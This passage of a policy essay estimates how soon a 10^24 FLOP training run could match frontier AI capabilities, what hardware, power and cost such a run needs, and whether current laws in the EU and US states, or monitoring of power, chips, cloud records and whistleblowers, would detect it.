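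In December 2025, Epoch AI put the rate at about 6-fold a year, with a range from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. The same year, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated a rate of 16-fold to 60-fold a year for catching up, which is how fast the compute needed to match an ability falls once a leading model has shown it. Later developers can copy published methods, collect better data and sometimes learn from the leading model's answers, so the compute needed to catch up should fall faster than the compute needed to reach new abilities for the first time. A group with little hardware would normally be catching up, so Scher's figure is more relevant to small training runs, though the uncertainty is also greatest for those runs.

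The number of years for a given reduction is

years = log(reduction) ÷ log(yearly factor)

The table applies this to the 500-fold reduction that would let a run of 10^24 FLOP match Grok 4.

| Yearly fall in compute | Basis | Years for a 500-fold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | Cotra's assumption in 2020 | 24 |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 5.7 |
| 6-fold | Epoch AI, December 2025 | 3.5 |
| 16-fold | Scher, low end | 2.2 |
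| 60-fold | Scher, high end | 1.5 |

If training efficiency improves 3-fold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, a 10^24 FLOP run would match Grok 4's capability in early 2031. At 6-fold a year, it would do so around the end of 2028, and at 60-fold, in early 2027.

These dates are for matching Grok 4's existing abilities. Grok 4 doesn't have a skilled adult's full range of abilities, so we can't use the dates to predict when a run of 10^24 FLOP will produce that range. An algorithm that matched Grok 4 with 500 times less compute might still need just as many trillions of words and fail at the same things. Barnett places this ordinary progress at one end of a spectrum and an entirely new, far more compute-efficient way of building AI at the other. Brain-like learning would probably be near the second end. It might arrive suddenly, even from a small team, or take decades, and we can't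 predict when by extrapolating from past improvements.

Governments have to count the years from when the first dangerous system appears. If a company trained one with 10^28 FLOP, small developers would need a 10,000-fold reduction in training compute to match it with 10^24. That would take 8.4 years if the requirement fell 3-fold a year, 5.1 years at 6-fold and 2.2 years at 60-fold. Ordinary progress would bring the requirement down to 10^24 FLOP without a brain-like algorithm, if it continued for long enough.

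It is uncertain whether this progress would continue. Researchers measured these rates while AI companies were rapidly increasing their spending on experiments, and a halt to large projects might slow the search for better methods. Progress on any one ability must also end eventually, because each ability requires some minimum amount of compute. Judging from the brain, this minimum is probably no higher than 10^24 FLOP for human abilities, if evolution's contribution can be replaced with little compute.

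### Cotra's efficiency assumptions in hindsight

Cotra's forecast shows how much depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses a report by John Crox that compares her assumptions, and those in Tom Davidson's 2023 update, with Epoch's later measurements. Cotra was fairly close on how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper. But she expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and Epoch's figure is 3.0. Over five years, the first rate makes each FLOP about 4 times as effective, and the second about 240 times.

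Epoch's figure, combined with the growth in hardware, implies that the compute available for a training run, adjusted for better algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year. Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold growth. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, its predicted date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

Alexander traces the mistake to a single study. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured how much compute later image-recognition networks needed to match AlexNet, a famous 2012 network. The best 2019 network needed 44 times less, so the requirement halved about every 16 months, or fell 1.7-fold a year. Cotra then assumed slower progress for transformative AI. She thought researchers could optimise directly for a narrow test like image recognition but not for a system that didn't exist yet, and that such a system might need separate advances in vision, language and movement.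 Later research found that the rate can differ tenfold between tasks, and that it is faster for hard tasks than for those that have become easy, like matching AlexNet, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements.

Cotra had warned that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on the other parts of her model. Alexander considers her error an honest mistake in an otherwise successful forecast, and thinks correcting that one number would have brought her date very close to current estimates.

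*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes this, arguing that the hard part was always estimating how much compute AGI needs and that Cotra got that seriously wrong. On this view, averaging several guesses fails when the process that generates them has no connection with reality, and the estimate from nematode brains was a sign of this. The essay also attributes much of the recent speed-up to models using more compute when answering, which Cotra didn't model. Alexander had considered that change too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. It matters more for small training runs, because a developer who can't afford a large one may be able to make up part of the difference by using more compute at inference, as DeepSeek did. A commenter replied that this quickly becomes more expensive than hiring people, which limits how far anyone can take it.

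Cotra estimated that the AI methods of 2020 were about 300 times worse than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. She drew on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys, solar panels with leaves, and a computer chip's energy use with the brain's. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passed on a criticism from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, that most of these comparisons have nothing to do with learning algorithms and would have given much the same answer for the algorithms of 2000 or 2040. Alexander asked whether everyone who had discussed Cotra's report had missed this.

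If Schneider-Joseph is right, the estimate never measured how far developers were from the brain's efficiency, and its closeness to the 500-fold gap between Grok 4 and a human lifetime is a coincidence. The 500-fold gap doesn't measure that distance either, because Grok 4 and a person learn different abilities. Grok 4 can answer examination questions in more subjects than any one person has studied, while a teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours. To measure the distance, researchers would need to compare the compute that a person and a model used to learn the same abilities.

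## What hardware a run of 10^24 operations needs

Whether a government would notice a run of 10^24 FLOP depends partly on how much hardware the run needs. An H100 at full speed performs roughly as many operations per second as the brain, so one chip would need about 32 years to perform 10^24 operations, as long as a person would. No developer would wait that long. To finish much sooner, a run needs many chips and a learning method that can be split across them.

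### Days, power and cost

Rearranging the chip-based formula for training compute gives the length of a run:

days = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × 86,400)

The last number is the seconds in a day. The table assumes 16-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation, slightly below the rate that Epoch's estimate implies for Grok 4. It covers 10^24 FLOP, as well as 10^22, the low end of Carlsmith's range for a lifetime, and 10^23, the total if the brain runs at Byrnes's upper bound.

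| Hardware | Power | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | Cost of 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 4090 gaming card | 0.45 kW | 7.6 years | 76 years | 760 years | $1.8 million |
| 16 H100s | 20 kW | 14 days | 145 days | 4 years | $1.6 million |
| 100 H100s | 130 kW | 2.3 days | 23 days | 230 days | $1.6 million |
| 1,000 H100s | 1.3 MW | 6 hours | 2.3 days | 23 days | $1.6 million |
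| One Vera Rubin rack (72 chips) | 180 kW | 19 hours | 8 days | 80 days | about $1.5 million |

The power figures for the H100s include servers and cooling. Epoch's estimates for Grok 4 imply about 1.26 kilowatts per chip, roughly what an average American home draws. The RTX 4090 figure is for the card alone. The last row shows the newest hardware of 2026, a Vera Rubin rack of 72 chips. NVIDIA rates the rack at 2.88 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, as much as 288 H100s. It says a 100-megawatt data centre can hold 40,000 of the chips, which is 180 kilowatts per rack. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* gives 1.8 kilowatts per chip, so the chips alone would draw about 130 kilowatts per rack.

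The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calculates that 16 H100s would take 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, a duration it calls "unprecedentedly long". It uses 16 because its proposed treaty would require monitoring of larger clusters. The formula gives 723 days if the chips run at full rated speed throughout. At half speed, the run takes four years.

A developer who wanted to finish in six months would need about 63 H100s at full speed, or about 130 at half speed. The 130 H100s would draw around 160 kilowatts. If the high end of Carlsmith's range is right and a lifetime takes 10^26 FLOP, finishing in six months at half speed would take about 13,000 H100s and 16 megawatts.

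The cost hardly varies from row to row, because a developer who rents ten times as many chips needs them for a tenth of the time. Renting gaming cards doesn't save money either. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*, a Chinese market report, lists an RTX 4090 at 1.92 yuan (about $0.27) an hour, which is slightly more per FLOP than an H100 costs.

The H100 costs in the table use $2.82 an hour, from the *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* by SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a similar transaction price, but also reports a median advertised price of $3.53 in mid-October, which would raise the cost of the run to about $2 million. MIRI's own figure is around a million dollars, and Matthew Barnett's 2023 figure was similar.

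Barnett expected the cost to keep falling, but for the H100 it has stopped. SemiAnalysis's figures put H100 rental at $6.62 an hour in late 2023 and $2.79 in July 2025, and the price has barely moved since. Longer contracts have become more expensive. SemiAnalysis's *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that H100 rental prices had risen 40 per cent by the spring of 2026, which it attributes to demand for AI coding tools and open models, and to AI companies spending the capital they had raised.

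Prices for newer chips are much less certain. The table uses $10.85 an hour per chip for the Rubin rack, the late-November price of the previous generation's B300 in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). A Rubin chip probably costs more. On the other hand, EconoTimes puts the B200, a close relative of the B300, at $9.52, while SemiAnalysis lists it at $3.68, so the two sources are probably not measuring the same thing.

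### How precise the arithmetic has to be

A FLOP count doesn't include the precision of the operations, and chips run much faster at lower precision. The Rubin rack performs 2.88 × 10^17 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, 1.26 × 10^18 with 8-bit numbers and 2.52 × 10^18 in NVIDIA's 4-bit format. At half those speeds, 10^24 operations would take 80, 18 or 9 days.

The gap between chips' speed at 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic and their speed at 16-bit is growing. According to SemiAnalysis, Rubin chips are about 3.5 times as fast as the previous generation at 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, but only about 1.6 times as fast at 16-bit.

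Synapses seem to need fewer than 8 bits, so a brain-like algorithm might do most of its work at low precision. Learning is harder at low precision because it consists of many tiny adjustments, and rounding can erase those smaller than the gap between representable values, so developers usually keep a more precise copy of the parameters. The 16-bit column is the cautious choice, and a well-designed run might finish several times faster.

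### Whether many chips can share one childhood

All these times assume that a developer can divide the work among the chips without losing much efficiency. To fit thirty years of learning into six months, the system has to learn 60 times faster than real time. A developer could speed up a single learner by spreading its network over many chips, or run 60 copies at ordinary speed, give each one different experiences, and merge what they learn.

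Byrnes considers the first method in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*. DeepMind trained AlphaStar in 14 days using 10^23 FLOP. At that pace, 10^24 FLOP would take 140 days, and the learner would get about 80 seconds of experience per second of real time. But this holds only if a brain-like algorithm can be divided among chips as easily as AlphaStar was. By AI Impacts' comparison, the brain sends so many signals between its parts that 2015 supercomputers could not quite match it even in real time. Taken at face value, that would mean training runs lasting decades.

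Byrnes thinks the comparison is too pessimistic. The benchmark behind it sends each signal to a random place, so in a large machine nearly every signal has to travel between chips, which is slow. But most of the brain's connections are short. If 400 chips each simulated an equal cube of brain, the cubes would be about 13.5 millimetres across, and most signals would stay on one chip. He estimates that this would cut the traffic between chips by a factor of about a thousand, though he isn't sure his calculation is right.

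The second method raises what Byrnes calls the parallel-experiences question. Suppose a developer makes ten copies of a model equivalent to an eight-year-old's brain. For an hour, one copy reads a book about trucks, another watches a programme about baking, a third builds a sandcastle in virtual reality, and so on. Can the developer combine everything the copies learned into one model that is at least as good as a single copy that did all ten things in turn?

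In the discussion below the essay, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that the answer is probably yes, since existing AI systems already learn this way. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, trained in a few hours because thousands of copies played simultaneously at a normal pace, and GPT-3 processed millions of tokens between parameter updates. He adds that the more varied the tasks, the more examples a system can usefully learn from at once. Animals don't learn like this, but an animal can't split into ten and merge again, so this kind of learning could not have evolved even if it works.

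However, parallel learning can use more compute. Branwen cites a 2021 experiment in which researchers trained an image-recognition network in 3,000 large steps of 50,000 images each, instead of the usual 117,000 steps of 128 images. The faster method therefore processed about ten times as many images in total. The extra compute is worthwhile when time is short, but a developer who has to stay within 10^24 FLOP could not use this method.

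Byrnes accepts that parallel learning helps, but some things have to be learned in order, such as multiplication before advanced algebra. He doesn't know whether parallel experience would shorten thirty years of learning to fifteen, five, or two. If it shortened them to five years, and the chips also ran each learner at ten times real-time speed, the run would last six months.

Today's systems may also be a poor guide here. Language models learn very well in parallel, but they need tens of thousands of times as much text as a person. People may learn so much from each experience partly because they interpret it in light of earlier ones, and copies that learn separately would lose some of that benefit. If so, a developer would have to give up some of the brain's efficiency to finish training quickly.

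If a system had to learn by controlling a real robot and talking to real people for 20,000 hours, the run would last more than two years, however many chips the developer had. Byrnes thinks this is unlikely. He expects nearly all the training to come from videos, books and virtual environments, which a developer can play at any speed, followed by a little practice in the real world.

### Memory and bandwidth

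A chip also has to store the network it is training and read it from memory, which FLOP counts don't measure. Byrnes and Jacob Cannell disagree by a factor of a thousand or more about how much memory a brain-like system needs.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes estimates that everything an adult brain has learned takes up about 10 gigabytes. He reasons that about a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge that language models also have, such as vocabulary and facts about famous people. He guesses that GPT-3 would fit into 100 gigabytes after compression and that it has about a hundred times as much of this knowledge as any person. That implies one gigabyte for a tenth of the cortex and ten for the whole. As a check, a person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate 10 gigabytes, which he thinks is too much if anything.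 An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory and can read 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could go through all of this knowledge 100 times a second.

In June 2024 Byrnes weakened the claim to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. That alone might take 3 gigabytes or more. A 100-gigabyte system would no longer fit on one gaming card, though it would fit on two H100s.

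Byrnes's second correction matters more for training. A learner may need to keep track of a huge number of possible explanations, nearly all of them wrong, in case evidence for one builds up. That takes far more memory than the knowledge it ends up with, and a system in training would be doing it all the time. Byrnes guesses that fewer than one in a hundred of the brain's signals are involved in this tracking, so his conclusions about *running* a system hardly change.

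Cannell thinks memory needs should be estimated by counting synapses rather than stored knowledge. A network that packs its knowledge tightly has to do more computation to use it, so he expects an efficient system to be much larger than its knowledge requires. At one byte each, 10^14 synapses take up 100 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 1,250 H100s. He had estimated that training a human-level system would take roughly 1,000 GPUs, because of memory rather than arithmetic. A commenter who designs AI chips reached similar figures of 68 terabytes and 960 A100s (the chip before the H100), at a total cost of perhaps $50 million. The arithmetic alone would need only 48 of those chips.

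The hardware must also read the network fast enough, not just store it. GPUs reach their rated speed by fetching each parameter from memory once and using it on many examples at the same time. If each parameter serves only one example at a time, Cannell says, the chip needs to read about one byte from memory for every operation. A single brain running at 10^14 operations a second would then need about 100 terabytes a second, the combined memory bandwidth of about a hundred RTX 4090s.

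Byrnes replies that nobody has to copy the brain synapse by synapse. Networks for speech, vision and robot control do at least a decent job, and he believes that each would compress to less than a gigabyte. He also compares GPT-3 with the language areas of the cortex, and estimates that the brain uses about ten times as many FLOP to process a thought. If the brain's enormous number of synapses were saving it computation, one would expect it to use fewer. Cannell, with different inputs, finds that the two use about the same amount. Neither comparison is strong evidence, because both treat one pass through GPT-3 as equivalent to about a third of a second of human thought.

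Hardware available in 2026 makes Cannell's requirement easier to meet. One Rubin rack has 20.7 terabytes of its fastest memory and can read 1,400 terabytes a second. Five racks, with 360 chips drawing about 900 kilowatts, could hold his 100-terabyte network. They could read 7,000 terabytes a second, enough to run the network at 70 times real time and complete thirty years of experience in about five and a half months. At the B300's price, this would cost about $15 million, ten times the estimate based on the FLOP count.

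Even that is the favourable end of Cannell's range, where a lifetime moves 10^23 bytes. He allows for up to 10^25. At 10^24 bytes, the same five racks would need four and a half years. Parallel experience would also reduce the data moved, because a chip training many copies of one network can read each parameter once for all of them. If brain-like learning has to happen in sequence, developers would lose that saving as well as the time saved by training in parallel.

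If Byrnes is right about memory, the FLOP table gives a reasonable estimate of the hardware needed. If Cannell is right, a run of 10^24 FLOP needs several hundred of the newest chips, or more than a thousand H100s, and most of their arithmetic capacity would go unused.

### Experiments before the final run

Developers need to experiment before the final training run, and published figures suggest that this takes a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, mostly on research and development. Only a minority of that research compute went into the final training runs of the models it released. DeepSeek put the cost of the final run of the model underneath R1 at about $5.6 million, and noted that this excluded earlier research and experiments.

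If the final run were a fifth of the total, a project with a 10^24 FLOP final run would need 5 × 10^24 FLOP in total. On H100s at half speed, that would cost about $8 million and take a hundred chips more than three years, or a thousand chips about four months. The one-fifth figure is only an illustration, because OpenAI's share includes work on many products and on ideas that led nowhere. A group that copies a published method can skip most of the search for one that works.

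Byrnes guesses that a brain-like system would need as few as one or two full-length runs, plus a great many small ones. He points to GPT-3, which he believes OpenAI trained at full size only once, after working out the settings on smaller models. If a run went wrong, developers might often be able to repair the partly trained model and continue.

OpenAI could rely on small experiments because it knew from earlier models how performance improves with size, but nobody would know this for a new kind of algorithm. Byrnes thinks it might take three to six years to turn the first working version into a polished system that trains on an industrial scale. Deep learning took about seven, from AlexNet in 2012 to GPT-2 in 2019, but its chips, software tools and trained engineers would mostly carry over to the new algorithm.

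The need to train in sequence could slow the experiments more than it slows the final run. If a defect only shows up after the equivalent of twenty years of experience, a small experiment won't reveal it, and the developer has to wait months for each attempt. Testing five versions at once, each in a six-month run of 10^24 FLOP, would take about 630 H100s running at half their peak speed, compared with about 130 for one version.

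## What present laws and monitoring would detect

A government could learn of a training run if the law requires the developer to report it or if officials find it themselves. The compute threshold at which legal duties begin may be far from the detection limit, the smallest run or cluster that officials could find on their own. A parliament could ban every run above 10^20 FLOP, for example, but one H100 at full speed could finish a run of that size in 28 hours, and inspectors would miss most such runs. Premise 5 is that a run of 10^24 FLOP is below the size that governments monitor, so whether the premise is true depends on both the threshold and the detection limit.

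The present compute thresholds depend on developers' own reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys the rules in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom. None of the three jurisdictions has an independent technical way to check whether a reported figure is accurate or whether a developer has reported all its training runs. The United Kingdom has no binding threshold, and its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers.

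### The thresholds in law

The European Union and California have compute thresholds in force in October 2026. New York and Illinois will add theirs on 1 January 2027.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and disclose certain information about them, and it puts heavier duties on developers of models that may pose "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission had first suggested 10^22, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

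The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the test has exceptions both above and below the threshold. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes an example from the guidelines in which a model above 10^23 FLOP is too narrow to count because it can only transcribe speech. A model below the threshold can still count if it competently performs a wide range of tasks. A system with the abilities of a skilled adult would fit that description, so the Act would probably cover it even if its developer had trained it with only 10^22 FLOP.

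But these duties fall on companies that place a model on the EU market, which normally happens after training has finished. A developer who never sold or released the model might owe the Commission nothing. The legal researcher Matteo Pistillo, however, concludes that the Act also applies, with narrow exceptions, to AI systems that a company uses only internally. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, accepts this but adds that nobody has worked out how the duties would apply to internal use in practice.

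The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of expecting it to, and must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also place a model trained with less compute in this category because of its capabilities, but it would first have to know about the model.

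California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to "frontier models", meaning general models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Developers must publish a short report when they release such a model and tell the state about any serious safety incident within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and, every three months, send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of the model.

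A training run of 10^24 FLOP is a hundred times below the threshold for any of these duties. The California legislature recognized this gap, finding at the start of the law that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, and must consider whether anyone other than the developer could verify who is covered.

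New York's law uses the same figures of 10^26 operations and $500 million. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* gives the starting date. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows 72 hours, not 15 days, for reporting an incident. Large developers cannot develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement that names their owners and contacts. The Act exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state, so lowering the compute figure would still not cover research on a university's cluster. The law also does not cover companies that only use, host or build on other people's models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements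 for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Illinois largely copied the other two states' laws but went further on audits. Its law, SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that all three states' laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, wherever the developer is based. That covers practically every major developer.

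The federal government now has no compute threshold of this kind. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025. California also chose 10^26, as DLA Piper (2025) notes, possibly following the order.

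The table lists the legal duties for a general model trained with each amount of compute. The outer columns show the low and high ends of Carlsmith's range for the compute of a human lifetime.

| Law | Status in October 2026 | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | Just over 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | None by the usual test, but a very capable model may count | Documentation, once the model is on the EU market | Notice to the Commission, risk assessment, incident reports |
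| California SB 53 | In force | None | None | Public report at release, incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | None | None | Public report at release, incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | From 1 January 2027 | None | None | Public safety disclosures, incident reports |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | None | None, except for biological models | Report to the federal government |

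Even the legal coverage in the right-hand column is weaker than it looks. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $160 million at the H100 prices used earlier, and a well-funded start-up could pay that with no revenue. It would have to publish a report and disclose incidents, but the civil penalties for breaking these rules (up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York) apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

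### Power use and the view from outside

To detect a run that the developer doesn't report, officials need other evidence, such as electricity use. Large training runs draw a lot of power at a steady rate for weeks, and utilities already meter it. Ansari's hardware paper reports proposals to roughly estimate a site's FLOP from its electricity consumption, and to find undeclared data centres with infrared cameras that detect their heat. Ansari rates power monitoring as ready now for coarse detection. Officials would need more evidence to identify AI training, because climate simulations and financial modelling also draw high, steady power. No published study has measured the method's false alarm rate, so nobody can say how small a site it would reliably find.

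Ansari's example of a recognisable power profile is BLOOM, an open language model that an international group of researchers trained in 2022. Its training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. A brain-lifetime run would draw about the same power, since the 130 H100s that could finish 10^24 FLOP in six months draw about 160 kilowatts. But BLOOM is weak evidence that officials could find such a run, because the researchers had announced their project and the machine running it was publicly known. An investigator who started from a city's electricity data would have to find a customer that uses about as much power as a supermarket.

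At the top of the brain estimate's range, a six-month run of 10^26 FLOP would draw 16 megawatts and need a purpose-built site with its own cooling plant and a substantial grid connection, all of which satellites can photograph. At the bottom, a six-month run of 10^22 FLOP would need one or two H100s, which draw about as much power as a hairdryer. A six-month run of 10^24 FLOP would be much closer to the smaller run in how hard it is to detect, because its 130 chips would fit in about seventeen standard servers, and satellites can't photograph servers inside an existing building.

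The only published numbers close to a detection limit are MIRI's, and they are judgements rather than measurements. MIRI considers a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips much more noticeable than a run of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips, and admits that a cluster of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable". The limit for an authority without special powers therefore probably lies between 16 and 100,000 chips. A brain-lifetime run on 130 chips is near the bottom of that range.

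### Chip sales and exports

A government could also track chips. Their production and use are so concentrated that it could start counting in only a few places. In principle, this method could cover any number of chips, however small, because a registry could list every one.

No such registry exists. The nearest thing is the US export controls that have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. They define restricted products by performance and also cover some chipmaking machines. Ansari quotes the researcher Haydn Belfield's description of the controls as the beginnings of a "de facto non-proliferation regime" for the best chips. But the controls apply at the point of sale and provide no way to confirm afterwards who is using a chip and for what, or to detect a chip resold through a third country. A company that orders 130 chips from a seller in its own country leaves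 no export record.

The concentration of AI chips helps authorities much more against large training runs than against small ones. One per cent of the GPUs that OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra, or about 1,000 chips, could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 23 days even if they were no faster than H100s. An authority that could account for 99 per cent of the world's AI chips would be very well placed to prevent another training run on the scale of Astra's, but the remaining 1 per cent would still be enough for a great many brain-lifetime runs.

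Site-level monitoring is also too coarse to detect small training runs inside large data centres. A 100-megawatt site full of Vera Rubin chips can do as much 16-bit arithmetic as 160,000 H100s, so a run that needed 130 H100s would use less than a thousandth of its capacity.

### Records held by cloud providers

Companies that rent out computing know far more than an outside observer because they already record, for billing and operations, which chips each customer uses, for how many hours, how the chips are connected and how much power they draw. Ansari cites Lennart Heim, a researcher on the governance of computing power, and his colleagues, who judge that governments could feasibly use these records for oversight. The data would be detailed enough to cover even a very small training run. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 560,000 H100-hours at half the chips' peak speed, all of which the provider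 would record.

Providers could tell AI training apart from other work. Researchers trained classifiers on signals from a computing cluster at MIT, such as power draw, network traffic and how busy each chip's memory is. The classifiers recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model. Some of these signals come from individual machines, so the method doesn't require a large training run.

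The classifiers depend on the operator's cooperation, and nobody has systematically tested them without it. A highly accurate classifier can also produce mostly false alarms if few jobs are AI training. Suppose one job in a hundred is, and the classifier is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds. Out of 10,000 jobs, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 training runs and wrongly flag 495 other jobs. Even a correct flag would show only that a customer is training some model, which is an ordinary use of rented GPUs.

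The larger gap is that no law in the table requires providers to look for small runs. The 2023 executive order was the most serious American attempt to involve providers. It required reports on clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second and had very fast internal connections, and it called for identity checks on foreign customers. A cluster at that threshold is equivalent to 100,000 H100s and could in theory perform 10^24 operations in under three hours. A cluster of 130 chips is almost 800 times smaller.

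Proposals for customer checks have mostly used similar thresholds. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of computing clusters to verify customers who bought enough computing to train a model covered by the bill. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill covered a model trained from scratch only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. Janet Egan and Heim have proposed that providers add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP and the warning came at a tenth of it, a brain-lifetime run would use only a tenth of the computing needed to trigger the warning.

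Governments could set a low detection limit for training on rented chips, because providers hold the records. The main drawbacks of searching those records are false alarms and the loss of customers' privacy. This system does not cover chips that an organisation owns and runs itself, and each provider sees only its own customers.

A meter inside every chip would cover both cases. H100s already contain counters that track their operations, but engineers designed these for debugging, not oversight. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a proper meter, and that chips with one would take another four years to become widespread. Counting from 2026, that would be the early 2030s at the earliest. The estimate for matching Grok 4 with 10^24 FLOP was earlier, late 2028 to early 2031, at the moderate rates of algorithmic progress.

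### Staff and published research

People who work on a project know its purpose, which can't be determined from meters or satellite images. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing or silencing employees who report a serious danger to the authorities, but this covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. The Illinois law also protects employees.

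SB 53's whistleblower protections apply only to employers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. For those employers, the protections cover dangers from any of their general-purpose models, whatever the size. An employee at OpenAI or Anthropic who was alarmed by an experiment using 10^24 FLOP would therefore be protected, but an employee at a start-up doing the same experiment wouldn't be, unless the start-up had also trained a frontier model. California's older, general whistleblower law mainly protects people who report that their employer is breaking the law, and a run of 10^24 FLOP isn't illegal in California.

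Whistleblowing can expose a project however little compute it uses, but it depends on someone involved being worried enough to speak up. A company with hundreds of researchers is likely to employ such a person, while a group of five may not. If brain-like algorithms reduced the number of people a project needed as well as the number of chips, whistleblowing would become less reliable at the same time as the other sources of warning.

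Published research covers even the smallest training runs. The BabyLM organisers published results for a model that took about 10^18 FLOP to train, a millionth of a brain lifetime. DeepSeek and OpenAI published enough about R1 and gpt-oss-120B for outsiders to estimate their training compute. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, researchers at Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP by the time the Commission issued its guidelines, and another 126 that might be. Outsiders were therefore unsure about more than a third of these models, even though they knew the models existed.

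All of this is voluntary and comes after the run is over. Publication is more useful as a warning that small runs have become dangerous. If someone publishes an algorithm that learns as efficiently as the brain, governments will have that warning, probably before many people have carried out such a run. If a company keeps the discovery secret, as companies increasingly do with their best methods, governments would lose this warning too.

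### Whether compute is the right thing to measure

Researchers disagree about whether FLOP thresholds are worth having, even for the large runs that officials can see. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025), by Pistillo, Van Arsdale, Heim and colleagues, makes the fullest case for them. Heim had argued along similar lines with Leonie Koessler in 2024. Pistillo and colleagues think compute has a combination of properties that no other measure of risk has. Every model needs compute to train, and more of it tends to produce a more capable model. It is a number, so people can't argue about its meaning as they might about "dangerous". The developer can estimate it before the run starts, and an inspector can check it afterwards. Because frontier runs cost millions of dollars, a high threshold would not affect small companies, universities or individuals.

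The comparison with the brain casts doubt on the link between compute and capability. It also turns the last advantage into a drawback, since the small groups that the rule leaves alone are the ones that premise 5 is about. Pistillo and colleagues recognise that better algorithms could greatly reduce the compute an advanced model needs, so they want governments to update the threshold regularly and use it as a filter to select models for closer examination. That examination will clear any harmless models the filter catches, but a dangerous model below the threshold would not be examined.

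Training compute has also been suggested as evidence where no law sets a threshold. A court deciding whether a developer should have foreseen some harm could treat a large training run as a sign that it should have. But by the same reasoning, a group that had trained a dangerous model with 10^24 FLOP could cite the run's modest size as evidence that it had no reason to expect harm.

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher who then led Cohere's research lab, criticized the use of compute thresholds in 2024. According to Ansari's summary in *Beyond Training*, she considers them shortsighted because the relationship between training compute and risk isn't stable, and a model trained with more compute isn't always riskier. She also faults them for ignoring improvements after training, since a developer can get much better results from the same model by using more compute on each answer. DeepSeek's R1 supports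 both points, since it overtook GPT-4 with much less training compute, partly by reasoning at length before answering.

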